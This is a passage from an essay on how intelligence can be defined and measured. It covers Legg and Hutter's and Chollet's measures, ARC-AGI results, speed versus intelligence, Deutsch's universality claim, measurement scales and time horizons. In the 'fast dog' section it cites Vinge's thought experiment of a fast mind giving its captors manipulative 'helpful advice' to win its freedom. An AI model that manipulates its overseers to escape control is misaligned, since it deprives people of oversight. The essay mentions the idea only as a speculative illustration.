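Leike and Hutter also showed that no agent dominates any other over all computable environments. If two agents ever act differently in the same situation, some environment produces that situation and then gives one of them the maximum reward forever and the other nothing.

### Efficiency in learning new skills

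Chollet's 2019 alternative covers only tasks that matter to people, because he argues that a measure of intelligence makes sense only for a stated range of tasks. He also distinguishes intelligence from skill, because developers can give a program skill through built-in knowledge or large amounts of practice. For example, OpenAI's program Five beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after practising for the equivalent of 45,000 years. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions found strategies that reliably beat it.

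In simplified form, each task contributes this amount to an agent's score:

value of the task × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are what the agent knows about the task at the start, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how much of the solution comes from neither the starting agent nor the practice examples. All three are measured as fractions of the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Suppose two agents reach the same skill on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.2. If the first needs experience of 0.2, its score is the task's value times its skill times 0.5/(0.2 + 0.2), or 1.25. If the second needs experience of 0.8, the last factor is 0.5/(0.2 + 0.8), or 0.5. Chollet averages these scores over the ways practice could go and over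 all the tasks in the range.

The two measures differ most in how they rate an enormous table that lists the right action for every situation. Legg and Hutter say they don't care whether an agent reasons cleverly or looks up answers, as long as it succeeds in many environments. Leike and Hutter prove that a long enough table of AIXI's actions would score almost as well as AIXI. In Chollet's view, such a table has skill but almost no intelligence, because the intelligence belongs to whoever compiled it. His definition is closer to what people usually mean by a quick learner, while Legg and Hutter's is more relevant to what a machine can do.

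Chollet's formula also depends on the choice of reference machine. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, gives an example in which generalisation difficulty is 1 bit divided by 100 bits, or 0.01. In a programming language that makes both lengths a million bits longer, it is 1,000,001 divided by 1,000,100, which is almost exactly 1. The same task therefore appears to need almost no generalisation in one language and almost total generalisation in the other. Gurevich adds that no program can calculate or even approximate these lengths, but he thinks the approach doesn't really depend on the formula.

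### The ARC tests

Chollet's practical test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), applies the same idea without the formula. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid and get every cell right. To limit priors, the tasks use no language and assume only basic knowledge of objects, goals, small numbers and geometry. To limit experience, each task gives few examples, and the final tasks are hidden from both developers and their systems.

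The third version, ARC-AGI-3, replaced the puzzles with small interactive games without instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines efficiency as the number of actions an agent needs in a game it has never seen. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the human baseline at launch in March 2026 was the second-best of ten first-time players. To score an AI system on a level, the human's number of actions was divided by the system's, and the result was squared, so a system that took ten times as many actions got 1%. Every leading model scored below 1% overall.

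By November the best systems had almost perfect scores on all three versions, according to ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests.

| System | Developer | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | OpenAI | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |

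Inkling 2 Small's scores suggest that learning an unfamiliar game takes something that solving grid puzzles doesn't. Scores also depend on the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, notes that GPT-6.2 also needed a special set-up for its 100%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use, but not software custom-made for the test. This is a sensible rule, since people also remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

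These results show that the best systems can now learn new games in as few moves as capable people. They are weaker evidence about efficiency in Chollet's full sense, which also counts what a system knew beforehand. The test limits what a player needs to know, but it can't adjust for what a model learned in training. It also doesn't count computation, and the 99.9% run cost $19,000. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy on ARC tests differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

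Another objection is that the tests measure skill at one kind of puzzle, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 raised the ARC-AGI-3 record from 7.8% to 30.2%, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the model improved much less on a private set of puzzle games, and did worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Developers may have trained it on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-3. These results are some evidence for the objection, but they concern one model, and the leading systems have improved greatly since then.

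ARC-AGI-3 scores are also a poor measure of how far a system exceeds people, because no system can score more than 100% on a level. The number of actions a system takes is a better measure. R&D World reports that in one run, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels it completed, and about half as many on average.

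## How intelligence differs from speed, memory and knowledge

ARC-AGI-3 counts a player's moves but not the time between them, so a system that makes the same moves a thousand times faster gets the same score. Legg and Hutter's measure also leaves out thinking time, because each environment does not change until the agent acts. Yet a faster agent can often achieve more. If that makes it more intelligent, a faster computer can raise a machine's intelligence without any new ideas, and some of the growth that Good expected would come from hardware.

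### Hutter's thought experiments

Hutter considers changing the speed of an agent, its environment, or both. If both speed up by the same factor, their interaction stays the same. If a simulated world ran twice as fast, the people in it would think twice as fast, but everything around them would also happen twice as fast. They would notice the change only if they could see the outside world, which would appear to slow down.

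If the agent alone speeds up, it can think for longer about each observation. This should lead to better decisions, but Hutter suspects that an agent can learn only so much from limited information, however long it thinks. A doctor may see more in an X-ray after an hour than after a minute, but will eventually need another test to learn more.

Speeding up only the environment has the same effect as slowing the agent down. Hutter compares this to having slow colleagues who suddenly start answering immediately. More information arrives before each decision, so decisions are better informed but less carefully reasoned, and eventually the agent receives more than it can process.

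How much extra speed helps depends on the task. It doesn't improve a program that already plays tic-tac-toe perfectly. In chess, a position allows about 30 moves, so a program that examines every line of play must do about 30 times the work to look one move further ahead. A computer a million times faster would let it look only about four moves further, counting each player's moves separately.

Hutter also considers two programs that respond identically to every input, one faster than the other. He doesn't say whether the faster one is more intelligent, and concludes that the boundary between speed and intelligence is hard to draw. The question is easier when there is a deadline. In chess played with a clock, the slower program can lose on time, so the two no longer achieve the same results. Speed therefore helps a program achieve its goals wherever time is limited, which includes most of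 the real world.

### The fast dog

Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, asked whether a thousand years of "doggy living" at very high speed would produce any human insight. A dog that thought a million times faster would experience a thousand years in under nine hours and presumably still couldn't do arithmetic.

Vinge thought speed alone would make a human mind formidable. He imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the captors. Each minute for them is nearly two years for the prisoner, which is ample time to devise "helpful advice" that would also lead to freedom. Vinge called this kind of advantage "weak superhumanity" and reserved "strong superhumanity" for something more than a faster human mind.

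In *Genius dogs*, a half-joking post to a mailing list, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) described how dogs could produce works of genius. He would train twenty poodles to carry out the basic operations of a Turing machine by pushing with a paw in response to coloured lights. He would then copy their brains onto a very fast computer and give them a program to follow. When some of them got bored and made mistakes, he would take the majority's answer. A Turing machine can run any program, so the poodles could run a simulation of a human genius.

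Sandberg (1997), in *Re: Genius dogs*, replied that the intelligence would belong to the whole system and not to the dogs, as a brain is intelligent and its neurons are not. Bostrom agreed. Sandberg also held that speed improves the ability to solve many problems in a given time, but not the ability to find good solutions. That seems right for the dog but too strong for people, who often find better solutions when they have longer to think. Finney (1997), in another reply, doubted that time helps people without limit. He argued that an average person would never arrive at general relativity, however long they worked on it, and suggested testing the idea by giving average people unlimited time on hard Mensa puzzles.

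### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

In a 1998 FAQ, Bostrom separated weak superintelligence, a human-like mind running faster, from strong superintelligence, which is also qualitatively superior. He warned that the distinction might not be clear-cut. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* has three forms, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster.
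- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and is best at tasks that divide into parts.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice can't do at all. It need not be faster than they are.

If a proof has a thousand steps and each depends on the one before, a mind ten times as fast finishes it in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary minds take about as long as one. The fast mind and the group do equally well at checking a thousand unrelated proofs. The guide concludes from this that a speed superintelligence can match anything a comparable collective one does. Groups also benefit from their members' different knowledge and approaches, but the guide notes that one fast mind could try several approaches in turn.

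Bostrom holds that speed, collective and quality superintelligence could each eventually create the other two, so in the long run all three could do the same tasks. This is plausible if each starts at the human level or above. The starting point matters because a dog could not design a better mind, however fast it thought.

### Memory and knowledge

In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published a challenge from the psychologist Steven Pinker. Pinker wrote that if superintelligence means extremely high IQ scores, it has existed since the 1970s, because a few lines of code could recall strings of digits far better than any person. Aaronson replied that he meant an agent as far beyond the mathematician John von Neumann in understanding and insight as von Neumann was beyond the average person, not one that merely had a better memory or calculated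 faster.

The AI researcher Yorick Wilks (2019) suggested that a superintelligence might owe its ability to a very large memory, provided it could find the right item efficiently. He doubted that speed in itself makes a program more intelligent. When there are few enough possible situations, memory can replace thought. A table of the best move in every tic-tac-toe position would fit in a booklet, and anyone who followed it would never lose. The same table for chess would need more than 10<sup>40</sup> entries, so chess players have to work out their moves.

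Knowledge is harder to separate from intelligence. A student who has learned calculus can solve problems that Archimedes couldn't, but nobody concludes that the student is more intelligent. Chollet's formula accounts for this by dividing by what the agent already knew, whereas Legg and Hutter's measure counts success in full even when it comes from prior knowledge. But some knowledge, such as algebra and the method of controlled experiments, changes how well a person can think about new problems.

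### Deutsch's argument that people are universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, argues that no mind could be fundamentally more intelligent than a human one. As he explains in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, he means that people are capable of every type of thinking that any other mind is capable of. His argument runs roughly as follows:

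1. The brain is a universal computer. Apart from limits of speed and memory, it can run any program.
2. Any special hardware that another mind has, such as a module for mathematical insight, is itself only a computer. An artificial device could do the same job for a person.
3. People can add speed and memory by using whatever technology the other mind uses.
4. Whatever else is needed to understand something is software, meaning ideas and knowledge, which people can acquire.
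5. Therefore people can understand anything that another mind can.

Finite automata, which are very simple machines with a fixed number of internal states, can't do everything that Turing machines can. But above a certain threshold, every machine can simulate every other, though some take much longer. In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson uses this to doubt that future AI could be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs. Nothing is as far above Turing machines as they are above finite automata. By analogy, he expects that we could follow a mind ten thousand times faster than ours by replaying its history in slow motion. Following one day of its thought would take a person about 27 years.

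The astrophysicist Martin Rees has speculated that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies in *The Beginning of Infinity*, quoted in *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, that if we lack only speed and memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If we lack anything else, he argues, then part of the world is inexplicable, and he compares believing that to believing in the supernatural. But an explanation could exist that minds built differently can grasp and ours can't, without anything supernatural about it.

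### Objections to Deutsch

Bostrom's poodles are a problem for the step from computing to understanding. They can carry out any program, so they are universal in the sense of the first premise, but they understand none of what they compute. A person who spent centuries executing an alien's program by hand might be in the same position. Deutsch doesn't simply confuse the two, since he treats a universal explainer as more than a universal computer. But the theory of computation then supports only part of his argument, because the claim that people can understand every explanation is a conjecture about human minds.

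He uses "can" broadly, as his view of apes shows. He guesses that someone could give an ape a fully human intellect by making intricate changes to its neurons, because it lacks the program and not the hardware. If so, an ape's potential is enormous, but we can't infer from this how intelligent an actual ape is. Likewise, the human potential to understand everything is compatible with large differences in what actual minds achieve.

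Patel objected that people themselves differ. More than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level on a literacy survey, and identical twins raised apart have very similar IQs. Deutsch attributed the literacy gap to culture and choice, and suggested that some unidentified feature of twins might lead adults to treat them alike. His explanation for the twins is strained, but his main conclusion doesn't depend on it, because two people could both be able to learn quantum computing even if one needed fifty times as long.

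The most damaging objection to universality is that it ignores how much time and memory a problem takes to solve. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) compares Deutsch's claim to saying that all universal computers are equally capable, although they differ in speed and memory. Deutsch accepts that speed and memory limit people, and says that some route-planning problems would take us longer than the age of the universe. He thinks better hardware solves this, but it often doesn't, because the time and memory needed depend far more on the method than on the machine.

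Multiplication shows how a better method can matter more than speed. Suppose two agents multiply a pair of 20-digit numbers, using methods that both work in principle for numbers of any size. One uses the school method, which takes about 400 small multiplications. The other adds the first number to itself up to 10<sup>20</sup> times, which could take about 3,200 years at a billion additions a second. A computer a million times faster would cut that to 28 hours, but even on that computer, 30-digit numbers could take about 30 million years. The school method would need only about 900 small multiplications.

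In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) argues that large enough quantitative gaps amount to differences in kind. He cites a letter in which the logician Kurt Gödel asked how quickly a machine could find proofs of a given length. There are 2<sup>1000</sup> possible proofs of 1,000 binary digits, and no computer could check them all before the universe had decayed into black holes and radiation. Deutsch could reply that a person can learn any better method that another mind discovers. That is a good reply about understanding, but a mind that discovers such methods first, or can use them when we can't, would still be ahead in practice.

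### Computation at answer time

Language models provide a practical way to test the effect of extra thinking time. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Users of many models can then choose an effort setting, which changes how much text the model generates while working on a problem but does not change its weights.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved about 11.5% of the problems in FrontierCode Diamond, a set of hard programming tasks, at low effort, 29.3% at the second-highest setting and 30.9% at maximum, according to Digital Applied (2026), which takes its figures from Anthropic's system card. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed near 5–6% at every setting. Extra time helped one model greatly and the other hardly at all, which resembles the outcome Finney predicted for people. Fable 5 at low effort still solved more than GPT-5.5 at its highest setting, so thinking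 time alone doesn't explain the difference between them.

More effort also brings diminishing returns. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ran the next version, Fable 5.1, at five effort settings. From the lowest setting to the highest, the amount of text grew elevenfold and the score on the company's index rose from 58 to 66, or about 2.3 points per doubling of text. More effort can even lower performance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, at high effort rather than maximum.

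Memory mattered more than effort when ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize ran the model with the standard software, which let it keep only notes, and with software that preserved its reasoning.

| Effort | Standard software: score | Cost | Reasoning preserved: score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
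| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Astra scored 34 points higher at no effort with its reasoning preserved than at maximum effort without it. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that when both set-ups solved a game at the same effort setting, preserving the reasoning also reduced the amount of text by 49%. A player who forgets the reasons for earlier moves has to work them out again. The weights were the same throughout, so the low scores in the first column understate what the model had learned to do.

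Whether the higher scores show more intelligence depends on what counts as the agent. If the agent is the whole running system, including its memory and time allowance, Fable 5 at maximum effort is a more intelligent agent than Fable 5 at low effort. Legg and Hutter's definition implies this, since it measures only what an agent achieves. If the agent is the set of weights, its intelligence is the same at every setting, and more effort only uses it more fully.

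The second description is more useful for comparing models, provided testers report results at several settings. A model's weights then correspond to a curve of scores, with one score for each effort setting. A model whose curve is higher everywhere is better however much time it gets. If two curves cross, the ranking depends on the time allowed, just as one chess player may win fast games and another slow ones.

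### How much room this leaves above humans

If speed and memory count as intelligence, then intelligence can rise far above the human level. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. Even if a machine needed a thousand switches in a row to match one neural signal, it could think 10,000 times faster than a person and complete a year's thought in 53 minutes. This is an estimate of what hardware permits, before physical limits apply, not a description of current models. Such growth requires faster chips and more memory, but not better ways of thinking.

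If only the quality of thought counts, it is less certain that intelligence can increase. On Deutsch's view there may be no room for improvement, because people already have every type of thinking there is. Hutter's comparison with animals suggests there is room, because humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster, and a better mind could differ from ours in the same way. Aaronson adds, in his exchange with Pinker, that the birth canal and the brain's energy supply limited the brain's size, and that evolution never selected it for skill at advanced mathematics. These are good reasons to expect some room for better thinking, but they don't show how much.

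Good's argument could draw on growth in both the speed and the quality of thought. A machine that thought no better than an engineer, but 10,000 times faster, could design its successor much sooner, at least where thinking takes up most of the time. It would still have to wait as long as anyone else for a factory to make the chips.

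## Whether a scale of intelligence has equal steps and a top

Speed has a unit, so a machine that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person is ahead by a definite amount. It is much less clear that a machine could be 10,000 times as intelligent, or even 10% more intelligent. Ranking agents by intelligence shows which of two is ahead but not by how much, and many claims about an intelligence explosion are about the size of the difference. Chalmers, for example, uses the gap between a person and a mouse as a yardstick.

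### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out the standard types of scale in 1946. Student and Read (2025), in *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples*, explain three of them by what the differences between numbers mean:

- An ordinal scale gives only an order. The Mohs scale ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which ones scratch which, so the step from 1 to 2 need not be the same amount of hardness as the step from 9 to 10.
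- An interval scale has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. Warming from 10°C to 20°C is the same change as warming from 20°C to 30°C. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, as converting them to 68°F and 50°F makes plain.
- A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense. Length and temperature in kelvins are examples.

Saying that one machine is more intelligent than another requires only an ordinal scale. Anyone who says progress is slowing down is comparing the sizes of successive steps, which requires an interval scale. Chalmers's proportionality thesis is about percentages, so it requires a ratio scale.

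### How psychologists assign IQ

Psychologists originally calculated IQ by dividing a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplying by 100. A five-year-old who did as well as an average ten-year-old had an IQ of 200. This formula doesn't work for adults, because average scores stop rising with age.

Modern tests assign IQ by rank. Designers give the test to a large sample of people and adjust the scores to follow a bell curve. According to Macmillan's *A.2 Converting Scores for Purposes of Comparison*, an appendix to a psychology textbook, IQ is then 100 + 15*z*, where *z* is the number of standard deviations a person's score is above the average. An IQ therefore indicates how rare a person's score is.

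| IQ | Standard deviations above average | People who score this high or higher |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1 in 2 |
| 115 | 1 | 1 in 6 |
| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 741 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 31,600 |
| 200 | 6.67 | 1 in 76 billion |

About 8.3 billion people are alive, so the person ranked first would have an IQ of about 195, and a score of 200 is rarer than one in 8.3 billion. By the same formula, an IQ of 1,000 would belong to one person in 10<sup>784</sup>. No population could contain such a person, so "an IQ of 1,000" has no meaning. A machine that answered every question on an IQ test correctly would get the top score, but that score wouldn't show how far above people it was.

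The steps between IQ scores are also not known to be equal amounts of intelligence. Suppose test designers had made scores double wherever IQ now rises by 15 points, so that people who now score 100, 115, 130, 145 and 160 would score 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The step from 145 to 160 would then be eight times as large as the step from 100 to 115, instead of the same size. Everyone would keep the same rank, so ranks can't be used to tell which version is right.

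Binet did not think his test measured intelligence. *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders* (Michell, 2012) quotes him as saying that the scale "does not permit the measure of the intelligence" and gives only "a hierarchy among diverse intelligences". Binet added that this hierarchy was as good as a measure for practical purposes. Lewis Terman, who adapted the test for American use, underlined the words about a hierarchy in his copy and wrote "meaning?" beside them.

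Joel Michell, an Australian psychologist, takes Binet to mean that people at different levels differ in kind as well as degree. He compares this to the security of prisons. One prison may be more secure than another because it has a higher wall, and a third more secure than both because it has better guards. We can rank the three by security, but they need not differ in the amount of any one thing.

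### Michell's objection

Michell (2000) had already argued more broadly, in *Normal Science, Pathological Science and Psychometrics*, that psychologists treat abilities as quantities without ever having seriously tested whether they are, and then ignore the omission. He called this a pathology of science.

Michell (2008) explains in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* that psychologists have theories about why one problem is harder than another, but no theory of what would make a problem require exactly twice as much ability. By contrast, "twice as long" has a meaning because a longer length always consists of a shorter one plus a remainder. Michell blames the missing theory on psychologists' wish to look scientific and on competition for research money. Those motives might explain why nobody ran the tests, but they are not evidence of what the tests would show. He rightly concludes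 only that nobody yet knows whether ability is a quantity.

### Testing for equal steps

You can measure a length by laying rods end to end, but nobody can do that with abilities. In 1964 R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey published a theory, called conjoint measurement, that offers another way to test for equal steps. It applies when two things might add up to produce a third, as a person's ability and a question's easiness might together determine the chance of a right answer. Suppose three groups of students answer three questions, with these percentages correct:

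| | Hard question | Medium question | Easy question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak group | 20% | 45% | 60% |
| Middle group | 40% | 55% | 80% |
| Strong group | 65% | 75% | 90% |

The groups and questions are in perfect order. Stronger groups do better on every question, and every group does better on easier questions. Yet no way of giving each group an ability and each question an easiness, and adding the two, can reproduce the table:

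1. The weak group does better on the medium question than the middle group does on the hard one (45% against 40%). Moving from the hard question to the medium one must therefore be worth more than moving from the weak group to the middle one.
2. The middle group does better on the easy question than the strong group does on the medium one (80% against 75%). Moving from medium to easy must be worth more than moving from middle to strong.
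3. Adding these together, moving from hard to easy must be worth more than moving from weak to strong. The weak group should therefore do better on the easy question than the strong group does on the hard one. In fact it does worse, with 60% against 65%.

The table would have passed this check, called double cancellation, if the weak group had scored 70% on the easy question. Data must pass it to fit an equal-step scale, but passing doesn't guarantee that they fit.

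The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch had proposed a formula of this additive kind in 1960:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *θ* − *b*

Here *p* is the chance of a right answer, *θ* is the person's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* (Perline, Wright and Wainer, 1979) presented Rasch's formula as a version of conjoint measurement that allows for chance. If the formula holds, one more unit of ability multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.7 everywhere on the scale.

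This is the basis of the main reply to Michell. Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, accept that his criticism applies to older methods, but say that researchers who use Rasch's formula and its relatives regularly test these formulas against data and reject the ones that don't fit. They concede that every such test also checks whether the answers depend on only one ability and whether the curve relating ability to success has the right shape, so none tests equal steps alone.

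The results of such tests are mixed. Perline and colleagues analysed the answers of 1,094 Danish military recruits to part of an intelligence test. Using the stricter of two versions of double cancellation, they found violations in 11% of the cases they could check. When they applied the same test to nine facts about the lives of released convicts, they found violations in 24%. They judged the recruits' answers a good fit, although the earlier study they used as a baseline had found violations in only 0.2% to 2.6% of cases. They could not tell how many violations were due to chance.

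Student and Read used simulations to test whether chance could explain the violations. They found violations in 8.1% of checks on 1,000 students' answers to 24 mathematics questions from a Swedish university entrance test. In 100 simulated data sets that obeyed Rasch's formula, the average was 5.4% and the highest was 6.9%. They therefore rejected the hypothesis that this test had equal steps, although the usual measures had suggested a good fit. *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales* (Domingue, 2014) applied a similar check to a reading test designed to have equal steps and found more than twice as many violations as in simulated data.

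Michell is therefore right that a good fit by the usual standards is poor evidence of equal steps. But failing the check doesn't show that ability isn't a quantity, because the questions may be flawed. Some may separate strong students from weak ones more sharply than others, or may test reading as well as arithmetic. Epoch AI's index allows for differences in sharpness by giving each benchmark its own slope. But a formula with varying slopes isn't additive in the way Rasch's is, so this argument for equal steps doesn't apply to the index.

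### Equal steps that depend on mistakes

Michell (2004), in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, answered that the equal steps in models like Rasch's come from what the models assume about error. He later developed this into a paradox. If testers could remove every distraction and lucky guess, people would solve every problem within their ability and none beyond it. Their answers would then rank them but not show how far apart they were. Better observation makes measurement more precise in other sciences, but here it would destroy the measurement. Michell compares this to a planetary system that an astronomer seems to see through haze, but which disappears when the haze clears.

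The psychometrician Klaas Sijtsma replied in 2012 that the error-free model ignores information about how far a person's ability is from a question's difficulty. Heene objected in *Additive conjoint measurement and the resistance toward falsifiability in psychology* (2013) that Sijtsma was assuming these distances mean something, which is the point in dispute.

Heene's objection is sound, but a Rasch scale can be useful without settling the dispute. When the formula fits, a step on the scale represents a definite change in the odds of success, but the fit does not show that equal changes in the odds are equal amounts of ability.

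### Chess ratings

Chess ratings show how much this further claim matters. In the Bradley–Terry model, each player has a strength, and the odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths. As Ord explains, an Elo rating, the standard rating in chess, is a logarithm of that strength. By convention, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. A player who leads by *d* points has an expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, of

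1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>)

Elo gaps, like the steps on a Rasch scale, depend on mistakes. If the better player always won, the results would rank the players without showing how far apart they are.

Suppose a program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 400 points every year.

| Year | Elo lead | Odds | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 0.909 |
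| 2 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 0.990 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 0.999 |

The program's progress in the same games can be described as linear, exponential or levelling off, depending on the measure. Its Elo lead grows by the same amount each year, its odds multiply by ten, and its expected score rises by 0.409, then 0.081, then 0.009. Ord complains that papers contrast the "linear" progress of chess programs with faster progress elsewhere, when they could as fairly call the chess progress exponential.

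Each column can be calculated from any other, so the games can't show which is the true measure of chess ability, only which is useful for a given purpose. Replacing the year-2 program with the year-3 program barely helps someone who wants to win most games, but it greatly helps someone who needs to win 100 in a row, whose chance of success rises from 37% to 90% if there are no draws.

Percentage gains in an Elo rating are meaningless. A rise from 2,000 to 2,200 is a gain of 10%. If the chess authorities added 1,000 points to everyone's rating, the same 200-point rise would be a gain of 6.7%, but every prediction about who beats whom would stay the same.

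The same problem affects arguments about diminishing returns. If gains halve with each generation, as Chalmers imagines, machines never get past a fixed limit. But someone could count each halving of the remaining distance to that limit as one step. On that scale, the same machines would climb about one step per generation forever. So a forecast of diminishing returns is informative only if the forecaster says what the returns are. They could be months saved in designing the next system, since months have equal steps and a true zero.

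### Whether there is a best possible agent

Changing the scores of a group of agents without changing their order can affect whether the scores have an upper limit, but not whether the group has a best member, which depends only on the order. Hutter's examples of tic-tac-toe, chess and AIXI show that the two questions can have different answers.

Perfect tic-tac-toe is so simple that programs can learn it by practising against themselves. Perfect chess is out of reach in practice, though Hutter adds that the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player. It probably doesn't contain enough for a perfect Go player, and one can easily invent a game that no computer in our universe could play perfectly.

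No computer could run AIXI, but agents that computers can run may get ever closer to its score on the universal intelligence measure. If so, there is always a more intelligent agent among them, even though their intelligence is bounded.

Hutter then shows how to remove the bound. If a chess program scores *I* on a scale where perfect play scores 1, replacing *I* with 1/(1 − *I*) turns scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 into 10, 100 and 1,000. If *I* rises steadily and reaches 1 on a certain date, the new score goes to infinity on that date. The program makes the same moves with either score. The odds in each row of the Elo table follow a version of the same formula, 1/(1 − *E*) − 1, where *E* is the expected score.

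Hutter thinks the original scale is more plausible. On it, a program that improves by 0.001 is only a tiny bit more intelligent, and a program that plays perfectly is 1,000 times as intelligent as one that scores 0.001, not infinitely more. This view relies on intuition, because it assumes that equal differences in *I* are equal differences in intelligence. Hutter allows that among agents close to AIXI, a tiny lead might decide which survives, much as a split second decides a race. In that situation, the transformed scale would better reflect what was at stake.

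Conversely, a scale can have no maximum even when the ability it measures does. The Elo formula allows any rating, but a perfect chess player would have a finite one. Even a player who picks moves at random has a tiny chance of playing a whole game perfectly, so the perfect player can't be certain to win every game against it, at least if they take turns to play White. The gap between their ratings is therefore finite. Similarly, the Epoch Capabilities Index has no maximum, but that isn't evidence that AI systems can improve forever.

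### Ord's similar measures

Ord gives a test for whether a change of scale affects claims about unlimited growth. He calls two measures "similar" if, whenever either grows without bound, the other does too. Elo ratings and odds are similar because Elo is a logarithmic scale of odds, and the logarithm of a number that grows without bound also grows without bound, though more slowly. Expected score is not similar to either, because it can never exceed 1.

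If one of two similar measures goes to infinity on a certain date, so does the other, although growth before that date can be linear by one measure and exponential by the other. All the measures in a family of similar ones therefore give the same answer about whether a model of self-improvement predicts infinite growth in finite time. But Ord's definition doesn't determine which family to use, and bounded and unbounded measures belong to different families.

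His example is the mean time between failures, a measure engineers use for machines. If time is counted in tasks, a system that succeeds at 90% of its tasks fails once in 10 on average, one that succeeds at 99% fails once in 100, and one that succeeds at 99.9% fails once in 1,000. The formula is 1/(1 − reliability), which is Hutter's transformation again. When reliability reaches 100%, the mean time between failures becomes infinite. Many systems never become perfectly reliable, but a perfectly reliable system is possible.

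Ord compares choosing a measure of intelligence to choosing coordinates for a black hole. The first mathematical description of a black hole contained an infinity at its edge, the event horizon. Decades later, physicists established that this infinity came from the coordinates used, though the one at the centre remains in any coordinates. Similarly, an intelligence explosion that reached infinity on one measure could be an ordinary event on another.

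### METR time horizons

The same reasoning applies to the time horizon, one of the most widely used measures of AI progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in 2025. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks at which the system succeeds 50% of the time. Time horizons have grown exponentially, or perhaps faster.

A time horizon is measured in hours, so its scale has equal steps and a true zero. The steps are equal in task length, but not necessarily in ability. Going from one hour to two may take more or less improvement than going from 100 hours to 101.

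Ord points out that the time horizon is somewhat like a mean time between failures. Suppose a system makes, on average, one fatal error for every ten hours' worth of human work, and errors are equally likely at every point. It then has an even chance of finishing a task of about seven hours. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon to about 14 hours. Under this assumption, the horizon becomes infinite only when the system stops making fatal errors. METR couldn't observe an infinite horizon, because its tasks take people at most 16 hours and it says the current version can't estimate longer horizons.

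Perfect reliability would be very valuable, but it would apply only to tasks like those in the benchmark, which are mostly routine professional work on a computer. As Ord notes, the system might still lack abilities that the benchmark doesn't test, such as creativity, learning from few examples, or continuing to learn after training. Other systems could also be better at the abilities the benchmark does test, by solving much harder problems or using much less computing power. Long tasks are not always hard, so a system might do a thousand hours of bookkeeping without a mistake and still be unable to find a one-page proof.

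## Limits set by physics, computation and missing information

A change of scale can remove a maximum on paper, but it can't make a chip use less energy or a forecast come true. Ord lists six ceilings in the world at which an intelligence explosion might level off:

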